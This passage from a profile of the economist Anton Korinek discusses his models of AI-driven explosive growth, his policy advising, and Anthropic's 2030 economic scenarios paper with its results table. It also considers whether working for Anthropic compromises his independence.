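Fully automating software research brings the sum to exactly 1, which is not quite enough. Automating 5 percent of everything else as well raises it to 1.33. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, the version the NBER issued later in 2026, simulates this combination and finds a "singularity" within six years. In the equations, a singularity means that output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy can do that, so the result is better read as a period of growth too fast for the model to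 describe.

Korinek gave a shorter estimate in September 2026, when he told Cole that a growth explosion might come "within as little as three years" if AI research were fully automated. The figure in both the published abstract and the column is six years, though he may have had a more extreme case in mind. Both periods begin once AI has taken over the research, and the model does not predict when that will happen.

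The result is also sensitive to β for software, which the authors admit is hard to measure. If β were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum in the six-year example would fall to 0.99 and growth would not explode.

Bottlenecks are a bigger problem. The 13 percent threshold and the six-year figure both depend on the assumption that more of one task can make up for a shortage of another more easily than Korinek and Suh had assumed. If a new drug still needs a three-year trial with human patients, even a million AI chemists cannot bring it to market before the trial ends. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that growth could still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They say their result describes what is possible. In a separate survey, Trammell and Korinek concluded that automating research alone might not transform growth, but automating all production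 would.

### Timelines, risks and planning

In public, Korinek has mostly argued that people should take the AI companies' forecasts seriously. In September 2025 he told Sablik that his best guess was that the companies were "not too wrong" about their timelines. One company's head had warned of 20 percent unemployment within one to five years, a warning Korinek thought nobody should dismiss. In August, after *Time* had named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI, he said, "We are not prepared." Perez reported in *UVA Darden's Anton Korinek Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People* that Korinek considered mass impoverishment a possible worst case and called it both an economic and a moral failure.

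Korinek also does not rule out a catastrophe caused by AI itself. He mentioned to Sablik a rough calculation by the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who found that it would be worth spending more than 1 percent of national income a year to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Korinek supports more spending on safety research but largely leaves the worst scenarios to others, because he doubts his economics can do much about them.

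He has also argued that if wages fall sharply, people will need something else to live on and governments will need something else to tax. He and Lee Lockwood, a Virginia colleague, have proposed moving from taxes on labor to taxes on consumption, which still bring in money when people live off investments. If AI companies eventually put most of their income into more machines, and human consumption becomes a small part of the economy, governments may have to tax the machines. In June 2025 he was working on a paper in favor of a "seed" universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

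Work also gives people structure, company and a sense of purpose. Korinek asked Sablik to imagine robots that could do any job for a penny a day. People who valued their work enough would keep working for a penny, as retired volunteers work for nothing, and the government would not need to intervene. But someone who stays home also deprives colleagues of company, which is another externality and could justify paying people to work.

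Many experts expect a slower transition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May poll on when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, in 2047. The milestone is demanding because a single occupation in which AI lagged would delay it. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages collapse before machines can do everything, so that collapse could come well before the panel's dates.

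In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) disagree with him more directly about speed. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. The economic statistics so far fit their view. Korinek told Cole in September 2026 that "you can't really see AI anywhere yet" in the big macroeconomic numbers. He thinks companies are still learning to use it and that productivity in office work is hard to measure.

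He responds to doubts about timing with *scenario planning*, preparing a plan for each of several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. He wrote about it for the IMF's magazine in 2023. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), he used the scenarios from his paper with Suh to argue that policy must be able to adapt. He told Sablik that nobody knows whether the radical forecasts will come true, but a government can have a plan ready and activate it once the direction is clearer. He was less cautious in a video published with Cole's article, where he said that AI "will completely change our world" in the coming few years.

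Planning makes sense even if the panel is right about 2050, because writing a plan costs little money. Knowing when to use it is harder. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly at first, much as they do under business as usual, so a finance minister who watched only wages might notice the difference too late. Some preparations, such as rebuilding a tax system, take years and would waste a lot of money if the emergency never came. For those, a government has to judge how likely each scenario is.

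### Building a field

Korinek told Sablik that until very recently almost no economists took transformative AI seriously. In August 2025 he launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) at Virginia with Lockwood and Basil Halperin, one of his co-authors on explosive growth. It does research and public education, and runs scenario-planning workshops for faculty and students from across the university. He described its subject to Cole as "not yesterday's AI, but tomorrow's AI." He advises other economists to stay in their own specialty and study how transformative AI would affect it. A labor economist, for example, would study jobs, and an expert on competition would study market structure.

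In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed a call for action to understand the economics of transformative AI. Korinek was among the first to sign.

He also organized an NBER workshop on the subject in September 2025, where Jones presented his calculation. On September 4, 2026, the NBER released the volume on transformative AI that he edited with Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson. Agrawal had also co-edited the 2019 NBER book in which Korinek and Stiglitz published their chapter on AI and unemployment.

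## Whom has he advised on AI, and what does working for an AI company mean for his independence?

Korinek advised governments and non-profits on transformative AI while he was persuading economists to study it. He started with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google and other technology companies set up in 2016. His 2025 CV lists him as a senior adviser there from 2020 to 2023 and a member of the steering committee for its project on shared prosperity.

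### Brookings and the case for a new agency

The Brookings Institution is a think tank in Washington. Korinek was a Rubenstein Fellow there from 2021 to 2023, a nonresident fellow in 2023–24 and a visiting fellow in 2024–25. The Brookings profile of Korinek now labels him simply "Expert" and lists no Brookings fellowship among his current positions, so the last one has probably ended. (The profile also places him at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank. His affiliation is with the European CEPR.)

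In December 2021 he published a Brookings report titled "Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence." He drew his lessons from the Facebook Files, internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked that year. Facebook's researchers had found that its ranking system rewarded angry posts. The system kept people on the site, as it was designed to, but much of the harm fell on others. He had made the same externality argument about debt in his papers on financial crises.

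He developed the point with Avital Balwit, a former student, in the chapter "Aligned with Whom?" An AI system may fail to do what its operator wants, an engineering problem the operator has every reason to fix. It may also do exactly what the operator wants and hurt everyone else. Better engineering does not solve the second problem, so Korinek and Balwit looked to rules and institutions.

### Frontier AI regulation

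From 2020, Korinek organized webinars for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization that began at Oxford University. He led its work on the economics of AI from 2021 to 2024. GovAI's best-known paper from those years is *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), which is about models capable enough to endanger public safety. Such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, people can misuse a model after its release, and copies of it can spread.

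The paper proposed a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report to the government, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licenses. A company would assess a new model's risks before release, let outsiders test the model, and keep watching for problems afterwards. Critics object that licensing favors large companies, which can afford to comply.

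Korinek was one of about two dozen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the paper is weak evidence of what he would have proposed alone. But he also defended the general approach in a December 2023 column against "gutting" Europe's AI safeguards and in a January 2024 *Lawfare* article with Markus Anderljung, the paper's lead author.

### The Senate, the G7 and central banks

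In November 2023 he gave a statement, "Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future," to the Senate's AI Insight Forum. His CV calls it testimony, though the forums were closed-door meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer organized, not formal hearings.

He and six others, including Justin Bullock and Baobao Zhang, edited the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which came out in April 2024. It contains his chapter with Balwit and another he wrote with Megan Juelfs on how society might prepare for a future without work.

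Later that year he served on an expert panel for the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. The panel's eight members included Luis Videgaray, a former finance minister of Mexico, the economist Philippe Aghion and the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. In December 2024 they delivered a report on AI and economic and financial policymaking.

He has kept advising central banks since joining Anthropic. *Transformative AI* (Korinek 2026), his slides for a Bank of England keynote in June, discusses how AI might affect the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates an economy nor holds it back. Companies push the rate up when they borrow to build data centers, while workers who fear for their jobs push it down by saving more. If office workers lose their jobs and stop eating out, lower interest rates are a blunt way to help, because they affect every kind of borrower. Korinek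 recommended taxes and public spending for that problem, so that the central bank can look after the economy as a whole.

Journalists noticed this work. McCance reports in *Vox Names Darden's Anton Korinek to 'Future Perfect 50' List* that Vox chose him in 2024 as one of the few economists thinking about AGI. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) listed him alongside Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. Editors choose people for such lists partly for variety and interest, so being included is evidence of public attention. Other economists' reviews and citations are a much better guide to the quality of his research.

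### From unpaid adviser to employee

Korinek gave talks at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. On April 28, 2025, Anthropic announced a council of economists to advise it on AI's effects on jobs and growth, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications*. Korinek was one of its ten members. Hendrick writes in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* that Korinek's role was to guide research and comment on the company's assessments of its economic impact. He took no pay, to keep his independence as a researcher.

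Less than a year later he became an employee. In March 2026 Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank led by its co-founder Jack Clark. It combines three existing research teams. One tests how dangerous the company's models could be, another studies how people use them, and the third, which Korinek joined, studies jobs and the wider economy. He leads its work on how transformative AI could change the nature of economic activity. The company's public policy staff, who promote its positions to governments, belong to a separate organization.

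### Three scenarios for 2030

His main publication there so far is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which he wrote with Chad Jones and three other Anthropic economists and which came out in September 2026. The paper describes what the American economy would look like in 2030 under different assumptions about AI, without predicting which scenario will happen or giving any of them a probability.

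Their model divides work into tasks and workers into two groups. About 62 percent of workers have cognitive jobs, in management, the professions, sales and offices. The rest, such as electricians and cooks, do work that AI does not take over in the model. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, some accountants have to look for other jobs, and unemployment rises because they cannot quickly become electricians.

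The gain in productivity is roughly

s × m × d × a

where

- s is the labor share before AI, 60 percent;
- m is the share of labor's tasks that AI can affect;
- d is how much of that work people actually do with AI;
- a is the gain each time they use it, measured in logarithms.

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, because automation makes machines more profitable and investors build more of them.

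The scenarios also differ in how AI is used. In the modest scenario, half of AI's work replaces human work and half helps people do theirs, and one new human task appears for every two that AI takes over. In the extreme scenario, nine-tenths of AI's work replaces human work, and no new human tasks appear.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labor's tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
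| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

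Workers as a group earn almost the same in the extreme scenario as they would without AI. If the economy without AI produces $100, workers get $60 of it. With AI it produces $132, and workers get 45 percent of that, or about $59. The owners of capital go from $40 to nearly $73, so they get practically all the growth.

Cognitive workers would have earned about $37 of the original $60. They lose about $12, and other workers gain nearly as much. Fully compensating cognitive workers would take about 9 percent of GDP every year, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy's total gain is almost three times the loss, so there would be enough money, but Korinek and colleagues note that no government has ever compensated workers on that scale for a change in technology.

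The result that workers break even depends heavily on how quickly investors can add machines. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its return. If it grew only 1 percent, GDP would be 21.3 percent higher, but labor's share would be 41.2 percent. Workers' total income would then be about half of the original GDP (0.412 × 1.213 ≈ 0.50), which is a sixth lower than before. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, workers' income would be about a sixth higher. Korinek and colleagues accept that the 3 percent figure is more optimistic than past saving rates suggest, but they chose it because AI companies raise money worldwide and can build data centers in a year or two.

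Korinek and his colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will replace workers or help them, and how long displaced workers will take to find a new kind of job. They then ran the answers of the 3,259 people who had answered every question about 2030 through the model. The typical result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher and unemployment at 4.6 percent, though respondents did not forecast those figures themselves. Opinions varied widely, with 39 percent expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40 percent saying it never would.

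The model leaves out catastrophic risks, recessions, financial crises and political reactions. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030. It doesn't account for laid-off workers cutting their spending and causing other people to lose their jobs, a surprising omission from an economist known for studying how one person's losses spread to others. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, pointed out that three Anthropic researchers had warned only the night before that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

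The model also leaves out most of the feedback between AI and research that is central to Korinek's work on explosive growth with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden. As a result, faster research adds less than 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues say this is likely an underestimate.

### What other economists said

Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive version of the model, lists the unresolved criticisms. Some reviewers doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

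In Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), Ben Moll, another reviewer, was skeptical about a growth explosion. He said it would require five things: automation spreading faster than ever before, people continuing to buy whatever AI makes cheap, enough demand for all the new output, AI improving itself, and no major cyber incident that destroyed trust.

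Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, praised the paper but thought it made adjustment look too hard. He argued that much of the shift between occupations happens without anyone losing a job, because old accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. He conceded that this would do little by 2030 but thought it would matter over ten years.

Tabarrok's second suggestion was to tax consumption instead of labor. If workers do 45 percent of the spending, each dollar of tax moved from labor to consumption saves them 55 cents. Korinek has proposed the same shift with Lockwood, so he and Tabarrok disagree less about the remedy than about how much of the problem it solves.

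He also pointed to times when governments found large sums quickly. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners about 5 percent of GDP after abolition. Both figures are well below 9 percent, and the British payment happened only once. Tabarrok is more convincing on retirement and training, but to show their effect he had to run the model for ten years, much longer than its makers trust it.

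### Working for Anthropic

Korinek's move to Anthropic gives readers a reason to be careful, because he now works for a company that sells the technology whose effects he studies. When he joined its council in 2025, he refused pay to protect his independence, and the same concern is stronger now that he is a paid employee.

The scenarios paper includes a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily Anthropic's, and his Bank of England slides include a similar one. Such disclaimers are normal, but the company was closely involved in the project. Anthropic credits Clark with providing "direction throughout" and plans to use the paper's model in developing its policy proposals. The estimate of how much work AI affects today comes from data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI.

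Publishing the assumptions is a better safeguard. Anyone can change them in the interactive version, and Tabarrok used its code to produce his own results. A reader who suspects that Anthropic's economists were too optimistic about capital can enter a lower number and see wages fall. It is also hard to see whom a bias would serve, since a scenario with 18 percent unemployment among office and professional workers makes AI look powerful but would not help sell it.

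Readers cannot tell from openness about one paper what a company chose not to publish. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs, told Tiku that former academics who had moved to the technology industry had sent him papers their new employers would not let them release. He did not name the companies, but he compared such jobs to studying climate change at Exxon, where "they're not going to let you write whatever you want."

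Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* reports that Tom Cunningham, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, complained that its economic research team was in effect an arm of its advocacy. Anthropic's list of reviewers for the scenarios paper includes a Tom Cunningham, presumably the same person.

Tiku names Korinek among the new hires, but the critics in the article talk about corporate research in general, and none accuses him of slanting or withholding anything. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher, expected the new hires to push for the release of more data, though she thought the public would lose out if they could not speak freely.

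Working inside the company may also give him influence he would not have as a professor. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the scenarios paper, said in September that his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them, as The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI Toward Augmenting Workers* (2026) reports. He added, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not." Korinek has argued for steering AI this way since at least 2020.

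His earlier funders had interests too. The Institute for New Economic Thinking supported him several times from 2012, and the Hewlett Foundation did so from 2021 to 2023. He also had grants from three organizations concerned about catastrophic risks from AI: the Long-Term Future Fund (2021–22), Longview Philanthropy (2022–23) and the Future of Life Institute (2025). In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful models, which conflicts with Anthropic's business plan. But all three share Anthropic's belief that AI may soon become extremely powerful, a belief Korinek held before any of them funded him.

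The job may affect his independence most on subjects related to Anthropic's profits. In January 2025 he and Jai Vipra published an article on whether a few companies would dominate the market for AI models. If he returned to that question now, he would be writing about his employer and its competitors.
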